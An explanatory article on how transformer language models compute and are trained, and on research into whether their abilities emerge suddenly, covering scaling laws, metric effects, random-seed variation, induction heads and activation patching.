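# Why large language models are opaque, and how cognitive science can study them

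## What is designed in a language model and what is learned

A large language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. The program can write answers, essays and software by picking a continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the process with the longer text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Each model contains an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers design the chain, and an automatic procedure called training finds values for the weights by running the network over enormous amounts of text.

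Because a model's numbers are learned rather than designed, the people who build it can print every one of them and still be unable to explain how it solves a particular problem. Following one prompt through the model makes the reason clearer.

### From a prompt to a prediction

After the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a likely next word is "are" rather than "is", because the verb has to agree with "keys", even though the singular noun "cabinet" is three words closer. Most current language models handle problems like this with a transformer, a network design from 2017.

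Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives "cious", "ing" and "pre" as typical pieces. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, and the vocabulary also includes single characters so that the software can spell out any word. According to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026), Meta's open model Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000.

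The model then looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. In Llama 3 70B each vector has 8,192 entries, so the lookup table alone holds about a billion numbers, all learned in training. The network also needs each token's position. Without it, as Phuong and Hutter point out, the network would process the sentence as an unordered bag of words.

So far the vector for "cabinet" contains nothing about keys. Attention heads change that. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw information from, and passes that information on. For each token it computes three new vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's vector by three matrices of weights. To update "cabinet", the head compares the query of "cabinet" with the key of every token so far, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. This gives one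 score per token, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token t = exp(q · kₜ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(q · kᵤ / √d)

Here q is the query, kₜ is the key of token t, d is the number of entries in each of these vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens the head may use. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The head's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the shares.

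Suppose the scores after the division are 2 for "keys", 1 for "cabinet" itself and 0 for "to", ignoring the other tokens. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give shares of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The vector at the last position now carries mostly information from "keys", the information required to favour "are". Later tokens in the text always get a share of zero, because the model has to predict them.

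Many attention heads run in parallel, each with its own weights, and another matrix merges their outputs. Each token's vector then goes separately through a feed-forward step, y = f(Wx + b), where W and b are weights and f is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The function has to be nonlinear because, as Havlík (2025) notes in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, a stack of purely linear layers would be equivalent to a single layer. Attention and the feed-forward step together make up one layer, whose output is the input to the next. The model adds the result of each step to the token's existing vector, so information from earlier layers can persist. All the numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They are computed anew for every prompt, while the weights stay the same in use.

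After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. For the cabinet prompt, they might be 0.5 for "are", 0.2 for "were", 0.01 for "is", and the rest spread over other tokens. The program either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It then appends that token to the prompt and runs the computation again.

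That is the entire procedure, apart from some rescaling of the vectors between steps. Phuong and Hutter describe a GPT-type transformer, including its training and use, in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Later designs vary the details. Serret describes changes to the rescaling, to the function f and to the way models store keys and values. But these designs don't add rules of grammar or arithmetic, so any such rules a model has must be in its weights.

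### How training sets the weights

A new network starts with random weights, so its predictions are useless. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improves them through a simple loop. The model predicts the next word at each point in a body of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025). People don't need to label the text, because the correct answer is the word that comes next.

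The measure of error is the loss. For a single token it is

loss = −log p(true next token)

With natural logarithms and the probabilities above, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69 if the text continues with "are" and 1.61 if it continues with "were". If the writer made a slip and wrote "is", the loss is 4.61, even though the model's prediction was more grammatical than the text. The objective rewards predicting what people wrote, so it rewards correct predictions only to the extent that people wrote what was correct.

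The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. They sum to 2.30, which is −log 0.1, where 0.1 is the probability the model gave to the three tokens in a row. Lowering the average loss therefore means making real text more probable under the model.

Gradient descent is a method for lowering the loss. For each weight, the computer calculates a slope, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly and all the others stayed the same. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The rule is θ ← θ − η · ∇loss(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, ∇loss for the list of slopes and η for the size of the step. Suppose one weight is 0.80, its slope is 2 and η is 0.01. The new value is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78,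 and this change by itself lowers the loss by about 0.04. The computer updates all the weights at once, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. In practice, developers use refinements of this rule, most often Adam.

The training procedure doesn't refer to nouns or verbs. If drawing information from "keys" lowers the loss over many sentences of this type, the updates will tend to push some attention heads towards doing so. If another method lowers the loss just as well, the model may learn that one instead, and the loss curve won't show which one it learned.

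Experiments on how abilities form use checkpoints and random seeds. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, so researchers can use a series of them to see what the model could do and when. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, including the starting weights and usually the order of the data. Havlík cites a 2021 finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion can have the same effect as drawing all the starting weights afresh. A mechanism found in one trained model may therefore be missing from another with the same design and data. After training, the same prompt gives the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. The variety that users see comes mostly from drawing each token at random according to those probabilities.

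A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a better reasoner. Developers show it examples of good answers, or have people rate its answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. They also give it problems whose answers a program can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. The goal differs from that of pretraining, but the method is again to adjust the same weights in small steps.

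### What people choose and what they do not write

People choose a language model's architecture, vocabulary, objective and pretraining text, as well as the tasks and ratings for post-training. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, observe that the objective is the one part people understand well, because they defined it. People do not write the representations and procedures that end up in the weights, such as how the model encodes that a noun is plural or the steps it takes to add two numbers.

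Addition shows how a language model differs from ordinary software. A programmer who writes a routine to add 348 and 275 digit by digit includes an instruction to carry the 1 when 8 plus 5 makes 13. A variable holds the carry, and the programmer can halt the program at any step and read it. If the routine gives a wrong answer, some line of code is wrong. When a language model is given the same sum, the computer executes the same instructions as it would for a request for a sonnet, with different activations. No line of code deals with carrying. The weights may contain something that works like a carry, or the model may reach 623 by a method not taught in school, and researchers have to investigate to find out which.

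*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers gave up this kind of control in stages. In the machine learning of the 1990s, developers stopped specifying how to solve a task and let an algorithm infer it from examples, but for hard problems in language and vision, experts still wrote the code that picked out useful features of the input. After about 2010, deep neural networks learned the features too. GPT-3, which was much larger than the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2, then showed an ability that nobody had planned, called in-context learning. It could take on a new task from a description or a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The paper calls this whole development "emergence", meaning that behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".

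An ability can fit that definition, because nobody constructed it, and still have ample support in the training data. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, give the example of ChatGPT producing plausible, though often illegal, chess moves, which is unsurprising because the web has many chess transcripts. They distinguish abilities for which the model saw no relevant data from abilities that its developers did not know they were training. They argue that nobody has shown a case of the first kind, since there is no good method for comparing a model's output with all of its training data. "Unprogrammed" is the safer word because it refers only to what the engineers wrote and leaves open what the model could have learned from its data.

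The definition of an emergent ability also needs updating. In-context learning surprised the developers of GPT-3, but a current model's skill at programming surprises no one, because developers now train deliberately for coding, mathematics and the use of tools such as web search. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) treats reasoning models, which get extra training by trial and error after pretraining, as a separate class. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) notes that people rarely use the word "emergent" for engineered systems, since someone designed or trained them to produce the behaviour in question. By contrast, nobody designed quartz to produce a voltage under pressure. A coding model is more like a bridge than like quartz in this respect, because its developers intended it to have the ability. But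 the engineers of a bridge also chose how it carries its load, whereas the developers of a coding model chose only which results to reward and did not design the mechanism that produces them.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

The word "emergent" causes much of the confusion in this field. Rogers and Luccioni count at least four uses of it in research on language models, one of which means little more than "learned". In the widest sense, an emergent ability is one that training produced and no one programmed. In a narrower sense, which Berti and colleagues trace to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and co-authors, it is an ability that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and could not be predicted from the smaller models. Researchers disagree about how many of these jumps in ability are real and how many come from the way tests are scored.

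The third sense of emergence comes from complexity science, the study of systems with very many interacting parts. In this sense, a property is emergent when the system as a whole has a new, simpler description that still predicts what it will do. For example, engineers can work out how water flows through a pipe from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without knowing where any molecule is. Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergence" for cases like this, whether or not the change is sudden. They think most claims of emergence in language models don't meet this definition.

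A skill can be emergent in one sense but not another, so evidence for emergence in one sense doesn't settle whether the skill is emergent in the others. For example, a model might get better at addition smoothly as it grows, in which case the skill is unprogrammed but doesn't jump with scale. Another skill might appear abruptly but have no description simpler than the model's weights.

### Why cognitive science has methods for this

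Cognitive science is the interdisciplinary study of the mind, with roots in psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. For about 70 years, its main subject has been a system that nobody designed and whose workings nobody can observe directly. People choose the right verb form after "the keys to the cabinet" without being able to say how they do it. So psychologists learned to work indirectly. They vary the material, record people's response times and errors, and ask which account of the hidden process would explain the pattern. For example, if speakers choose the wrong verb form more often when a noun of the wrong number comes right before the verb, that is a clue to how they keep track of the subject. Neuroscientists also measure brain activity and, where they can, intervene on it.

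Ku and colleagues argue that these methods can also be applied to language models. They sort the methods by the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate the problem a system solves from its algorithm and its physical parts. Part of their argument is that the companies behind many leading models publish neither the weights nor the training data. Outside researchers therefore have only behaviour as evidence, roughly as psychologists did before brain imaging.

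A language model with public weights is in some respects easier to study than a person. A researcher can record every activation, run the same prompt a thousand times, or change a single number inside the network and see how this affects the answer. But a model is harder to study in one respect, because its pretraining data may well include the test and the paper that explains the answers, whereas a volunteer in a psychology experiment has probably never seen the test before.

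## Tests across model sizes: do abilities appear suddenly?

When developers train one design of language model at several sizes, the loss falls along a regular curve. If the amount of training text stays fixed, a common formula for the curve is

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where N is the number of weights and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Researchers fit L∞, N₀ and α to the models they have already trained. They call such a curve a scaling law, and developers use it to estimate the loss of a large model before they pay for it.

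Individual skills don't necessarily follow the same curve. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. Any one skill affects only a tiny part of what a model predicts, so it can change quickly while the average loss hardly changes.

### Three-digit addition and the original claim

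The standard example of an apparently sudden ability is three-digit addition in GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes. The researchers showed each model a few solved sums, asked it a question such as "What is 556 plus 497?", and gave credit only for a completely correct answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the largest model, with 175 billion weights, got 80.2 per cent of these additions right, while the next largest, with 13 billion, got fewer than 10 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues give 8 per cent for the 13-billion model and less than 1 per cent for every model below 6 billion. On a graph this looks like a flat line with a steep rise at the end. But GPT-3 had no sizes between 13 and 175 billion weights, so the data can't show how steep the rise was within that thirteenfold increase. Current models add three-digit numbers easily,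 so the example is now useful only as evidence of how such skills develop.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) generalised from cases like this. They used "emergent" in its narrower sense, for an ability that appears only in larger models and that nobody could have predicted from the smaller ones. They collected published results for five families of models and plotted the scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Most of the tests used few-shot prompts, which contain a handful of solved examples. They counted an ability as emergent if scores on the task stayed at the level of guessing up to some size and then rose well above it. Their examples included arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25 per cent.

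Results on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show why people found the claim striking. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion weights, and its developers suspected the cause was its architecture, which reads text only from left to right. Google's PaLM, which has the same left-to-right design, later scored above chance at 540 billion weights. Anyone who had looked only at the smaller models would have wrongly concluded that this design couldn't do the task.

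But the size at which an ability appeared differed between model families. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 began to improve sharply at 13 billion weights and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. On MMLU, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, did about as well as Gopher, a model from the same laboratory with 280 billion. Wei and colleagues warned that these thresholds were not fixed properties of the abilities, and that better data or training could lower them. This has since happened. Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion weights beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU, with less training compute.

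### How scoring can turn a slope into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the choice of metric, the rule for turning answers into a score. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently. The probability that the whole answer is right is p⁵, while the expected number of wrong tokens is 5 × (1 − p).

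| Probability that one token is right | Probability that the whole answer is right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

For the same models, counting wrong tokens shows steady progress from the first row to the last, while counting only perfect answers shows almost none at first and then a steep climb. The climb is steep because the slope of p⁵, 5p⁴, is about ten times as large at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.5. Longer answers exaggerate the effect. With 20 tokens, a model that gets 90 per cent of tokens right produces a perfect answer only 12 per cent of the time, and one that gets 99 per cent right does so 82 per cent of the time.

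The same argument links these scores to the scaling law. Since the loss on a token is −log p, an average loss of L on each of n tokens gives a probability of exp(−nL) for the whole answer. The loss can fall smoothly while this probability stays near zero and then rises sharply.

Small tests also make abilities seem to appear suddenly. At p = 0.2, a model gets a five-token answer right about once in 3,000 attempts. On a test of 1,000 questions, it would most likely score zero, as would a model with no ability. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a critique of claims about general intelligence in language models, adds that testing only a few widely spaced model sizes makes a steep curve look like a break.

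GPT-3's addition scores fit this account reasonably well. If a correct sum needed three independent correct digits, a score of 8 per cent would correspond to a success rate of 0.43 per digit, and 80 per cent to 0.93. The models that scored below 1 per cent would have had rates below 0.22. The improvement per digit is still large, but it doesn't start from zero. The calculation is rough because some sums have four digits, one token can hold several digits, and a missed carry can spoil two digits at once.

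Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored GPT-3's real answers to arithmetic problems using token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. Quanta Magazine reported that, by this measure, the digits became steadily more accurate as the models grew, and the jump disappeared. They also chose metrics that produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had claimed any.

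Wei and colleagues raised part of this objection themselves when they made the original claim. They noted that scoring long answers by exact match could hide small, compounding improvements. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were flat. They replied that many of the jumps occurred on tasks where the model only picks one of a few options, so errors cannot compound over a long answer.

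Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. If the probability of the right option rises slowly from 0.24 to 0.28 as models get larger, while the most probable wrong option stays at 0.26, the score on that question flips from 0 to 1. But a test has hundreds or thousands of questions, and if they flip at different model sizes, the average will still rise gradually. The average jumps only if many questions flip at about the same size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

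Exact match can still be a good metric. Havlík points out that Schaeffer's group objected to inferring unpredictability from a jump in scores, not to all-or-nothing scores as such. For someone who uses a model to add up invoices, a total with one wrong digit is useless. For that person the ability does arrive late and quickly, even if the model improved gradually.

### Thresholds that remain under smoother scores

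In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the objection by training more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, and each was trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers tested checkpoints of these three on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size.

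Models with equal losses got about the same scores, whether they were small models trained on a lot of text or large models trained on less. On eight of the benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

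To test whether the metric caused the sudden rise, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability the model gave to the correct option stayed flat and then rose at the same threshold. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options 25 per cent scores (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it was no better than the 0.75 from this uniform guess. A confidently wrong model scores worse than 0.75, so it can improve just by becoming less confident.

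This is good evidence that performance on some tasks starts to improve only past a threshold, whichever metric is used, although Du and colleagues tried continuous scores only on the two exams and not on the mathematics problems. It is weaker evidence for a jump, because scores climbed gradually after the threshold. The figure of 2.2 is specific to these models, since the loss depends on the tokens and the training text. Du and colleagues suggest that the two groups of tasks differ in difficulty. The multiple-choice format can't fully explain the difference, because the reading test used a similar format and its scores improved from the start.

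A threshold in the loss also explains why thresholds in size move around. If an ability needs a loss below η, the scaling law gives the smallest model that has it:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With invented values of N₀ = 1 billion, α = 0.3, η = 2.2 and L∞ = 1.7, the model needs about 10 billion weights. If more training text lowers L∞ to 1.6, it needs only about 5.5 billion. Du's group therefore proposed defining an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have.

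*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu et al., 2023) challenged the original claim on different grounds, arguing that most of the supposed new abilities were in-context learning combined with memorised facts and knowledge of language. On this view, instruction tuning, a kind of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions, makes in-context learning work even when the prompt has no examples. A model that seems to acquire logic, translation and arithmetic at one size would then have acquired one general skill that it uses in many tests.

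Some of the results that Wei and colleagues collected fit this explanation. Instruction tuning lowered the scores of Google models with 8 billion weights or fewer and helped only at about 68 billion. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought) also began to help at roughly that size. But other researchers soon got good instruction-following from smaller models with a different design, so the size needed was again not fixed. Lu's explanation leaves fewer abilities to explain, but we still need to explain how in-context learning arises. Checkpoints from a single training run are better suited to that question than comparisons between finished models.

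### The same model trained hundreds of times

Nearly all graphs of ability against model size rest on one training run per size, because large models are too expensive to train more than once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that a bug left some test questions in GPT-3's training data and that OpenAI could not afford to train the model again. So these graphs usually can't show whether a second run at the same size would have given the same result.

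In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, first released in 2025, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers small enough to retrain many times. They trained the models from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers to see whether they had learned a method that works beyond the lengths in training. They made the task feasible by having the models write the answer starting from the last digit, with markers showing which digits belong together. One series of models had six layers and between one and 12 attention heads per layer. Another had eight heads per layer and between one and 12 layers. The researchers trained 200 models of each size, differing only in their random seed.

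At many sizes, some models added most of the longer numbers correctly while others with the same design and training mostly failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share that scored above 20 per cent rose gradually, and so did the average score of those models. But the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success at a certain size. A researcher who trains one model per size is likely to get something close to the most common result, and so will often see a jump.

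Suppose, for example, that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, and that successful models score 90 per cent on the test and failed ones score 5 per cent. Averaged over many seeds, the score rises steadily, from 22 to 39, 56 and 73 per cent. Now suppose each laboratory trains just one model per size. Every score it records will be either 5 or 90 per cent, so no laboratory will see the steady rise. About 54 per cent of laboratories will see a single jump from 5 to 90, but they will disagree about the size at which it happens. Another 39 per cent will see a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

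Zhao and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in their own data. They trained 250 models of each size on a second task, counting upwards from one number to another. Some seeds produced an almost straight line across sizes, and others a sharp jump. As the networks got wider, the average score fell for a while before rising again. It fell because a smaller share of the models succeeded, although the successful ones kept improving throughout.

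Exact match exaggerates differences on long answers such as 40-digit sums, so it could have created the two clusters. The researchers therefore also used a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token in each answer. They didn't use the average because one wrong token makes the whole sum wrong, and averaging over 40 tokens would hide it. The results still formed two clusters with this score.

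One change with size really was sudden. The smallest networks all failed, and successful ones first appeared at three layers or at two heads per layer. Below some minimum size, the network apparently can't represent the method. In the counting task, one-layer networks were nearly perfect on the lengths they had trained on but never generalised to longer sequences, however wide the networks were. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, and a graph with one run per size usually wouldn't show it.

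The next experiment used a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. Training 80 such models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers made 80 copies of the existing one. In each copy they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the final output matrix with random numbers, then trained the whole copy further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the required format. With 10 per cent, the copies formed two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25 per cent. With more than 20 per cent, all 80 copies reached about the level of guessing or better. A larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, did so with only 10 per cent.

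The split at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, and a single cluster was very unlikely according to a statistical test (p < 0.001). In some other mixtures, clusters appeared in the loss but not in the accuracy scores, the opposite of what the metric explanation predicts. The pretraining loss of the copies formed one smooth cluster, so the split was specific to the task.

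However, the upper cluster begins at 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The clusters differ mostly in whether a copy had learned to answer a multiple-choice question in the required form, and only the copies above 25 per cent had clearly recovered some knowledge as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models suddenly learn an answer format than that they suddenly learn law or history.

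A third experiment tested how models form questions. Turning "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question requires moving the main verb's "does" to the front, giving "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training examples of questions fitted both rules. Of 80 small transformers with six layers, most applied the correct rule every time, and some applied the wrong one every time. Networks with three layers scored about 70 per cent and mostly followed neither rule consistently. Larger networks were more likely to settle on a rule, but the seed still affected which one.

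These results complicate both sides of the older dispute. Those who believed in jumps thought an ability became possible only at a particular size. In these experiments, much smaller models could learn it, and size mostly affected how likely a training run was to do so. Those who blamed the metric expected smooth scores to show smooth progress. Here, two models of the same size differed greatly on any score, because one had learned the method and the other had not. Zhao and colleagues point out that Schaeffer's earlier analysis had already left about 8 per cent of the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench unexplained. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still presents the dispute as one between sudden abilities and the choice of metric.

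We don't know how far the finding extends to large models. The addition networks had at most 12 layers and learned a single artificial task, whereas a large language model learns thousands of skills at once, which may compete for its capacity or support one another. The Qwen copies shared almost all their starting weights, which probably reduced the variation between them. The researchers had also destroyed the part that turns the model's internal activations into answers, which probably made failures of format more common than in ordinary training. Nobody has pretrained a model of GPT-3's size 80 times, so we don't know whether a second 13-billion-weight GPT-3 would have added well or whether every one would have scored 8 per cent.

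The finding also matters for Du and colleagues' result, in which models of different sizes fell closely along one curve. Only their three main models crossed the threshold on the four hard benchmarks. The 28 smaller models they trained for a separate comparison, on at most 500 billion tokens each, stayed near chance. Three runs are too few to show whether crossing the threshold depends partly on luck.

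### Forecasting abilities from scale

As of 2026, developers can forecast pretraining loss well if the design and data stay similar. From the loss, they can estimate scores fairly well on tasks that smaller models already do better than chance. For the three main models of Du and colleagues, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.95 or stronger on the eight benchmarks that improved from the start. A correlation of −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score. On MMLU the correlation was −0.80, because scores stayed flat for a long stretch before the threshold. These figures describe models that already existed. A developer whose largest model is still on the flat stretch cannot tell from the graph at what loss scores will start to rise, or whether they will.

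A good forecast of a smooth quantity can still give a poor forecast of the result people care about. Suppose a developer predicts that the next model will get 95 per cent of tokens right in 20-token answers, and the true figure is 97 per cent. The developer would have forecast that 36 per cent of answers would be perfect, but the real figure would be 54 per cent. A smoother metric helps the developer notice progress early, but a small error in forecasting it still becomes a large one when they convert the forecast into complete answers.

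Zhao and colleagues conclude that if training outcomes fall into clusters, a forecast needs two numbers: the probability that a run acquires the ability, and how well a successful run then performs. A laboratory can estimate both for small models by repeating the training, but it gets only one attempt at its largest model. Even a perfect forecast for that model might therefore be "a 70 per cent chance of scoring about 90 per cent". Zhao's group also cites a 2024 study by Snell and co-authors, which found that extra training on a particular task made the ability appear in smaller models than usual. A developer might be able to use this to look for an ability with less computing, before it shows up in ordinary tests.

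Post-training makes size an even weaker guide to ability. Two models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in mathematics if one was also trained on thousands of problems with automatically checked answers, and the scaling law for pretraining doesn't account for that extra training. Du and colleagues note that instruction tuning alone can raise scores on MMLU and school mathematics, two of the benchmarks on which they found a threshold. The thresholds in Wei's survey come from models with little or no post-training. By contrast, the unmodified Qwen2.5-0.5B scores above chance on MMLU with less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's weights.

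All of these methods forecast scores on a particular test, so developers can't use them to predict an ability that nobody has written a test for. Ganguli and colleagues point out that people can give a language model any text, so a whole area of competence may go unnoticed until someone happens to try it. They consider this a safety problem because harmful abilities could arise in the same way as useful ones.

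## Training followed step by step: how an ability forms

Comparing finished models can show which of them have an ability, but not how training produced it. Comparing a baby who can't talk with a child who can has the same limitation, so developmental psychologists test the same children repeatedly as they grow. Researchers can do this with a language model by running the same tests on a series of checkpoints saved during training. They can also look inside each checkpoint to see which components have changed, or retrain the model with one thing altered.

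### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the best-known study of this kind, followed 34 transformers through training to look for the source of in-context learning. The candidate was a pair of attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

In the text "Mrs Plum met Mrs", "Plum" is a good guess for the next word, even for a reader who has never heard of Mrs Plum. If each word is one token, a previous-token head in an early layer adds to each token's vector information about the token just before it. An induction head in a later layer uses this information to match its query at the last "Mrs" to any token that came right after an earlier "Mrs", here "Plum".

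| Token | What the previous-token head adds | Does it match the query? |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs | nothing | no |
| Plum | "comes after Mrs" | yes |
| met | "comes after Plum" | no |
| Mrs | "comes after met" | no |

If the match gets a score of 4 and the other tokens get 0, softmax gives "Plum" 95 per cent of the attention. The induction head then copies information from "Plum" to the last position, which makes "Plum" more probable as the next token. The method works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by testing heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. A model with one layer can't use this method, because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output and all the heads in a layer run at the same time.

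To track in-context learning, the researchers measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. For the large models, the rise came within the first 1 or 2 per cent of training. Before it, the probability a model gave the correct token was typically at most 1.16 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th; afterwards it was about 1.5 times as high. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

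The models accordingly got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They got worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter" there, because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

Two changes can happen together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the design. They let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

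new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. The mixing replaces the previous-token head, so an induction head can work within a single layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In another test, the researchers removed induction heads from small trained models that had no feed-forward steps, and the models lost almost all of their in-context learning.

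The evidence for large models is weaker. The researchers had no removal experiments for their largest models and only about 15 checkpoints of each. They acknowledged that models might be learning a more general ability at this point, combining heads across layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. Their measure is also broad, since a model could get better at predicting late tokens without getting better at picking up a new task from examples.

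Later experiments studied the jump. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer had to choose between two labels using examples in its prompt. Its accuracy stayed at 50 per cent for a while, then rose to 99.99 per cent as its induction heads formed. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, cites a 2024 result by Singh and co-authors in which many heads became induction heads gradually, and only the sum of their contributions looked sudden.

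### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, asked what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Their models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size.

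In the main task, the model reads a string of tokens and then the same string again without its last token, which it has to predict. The researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct token the highest probability. Some of the smaller models never reached that point. All ten models with 160 million weights did, as did all ten with 410 million, and larger models tended to succeed earlier. Models of the same size trained from different random seeds learned the task at very different times, so chance affects when a model acquires an ability as well as whether it does.

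In each run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. However, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart for most of training. The jump therefore happened within 0.7 per cent of the training run, and it could look gradual on a finer scale.

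The researchers then compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it by running the same prompt through both. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced one head's attention pattern (the share of attention it gives each token) with the pattern from the later checkpoint, and left all the weights unchanged. This is a form of activation patching. After trying every head separately, they picked the 16 heads where the replacement raised the probability of the correct token most, and replaced their patterns together.

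This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, and replacing fewer heads closed less of it. The earlier checkpoint could apparently already do the rest of the computation and only lacked the right sources of information. The important heads included a previous-token head and a copying head, both of which had spread their attention almost evenly before the jump.

Three more tasks gave similar results. In one, a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". At the last position, one head gave much of its attention to "John" before the jump and most of it to "Mary" afterwards.

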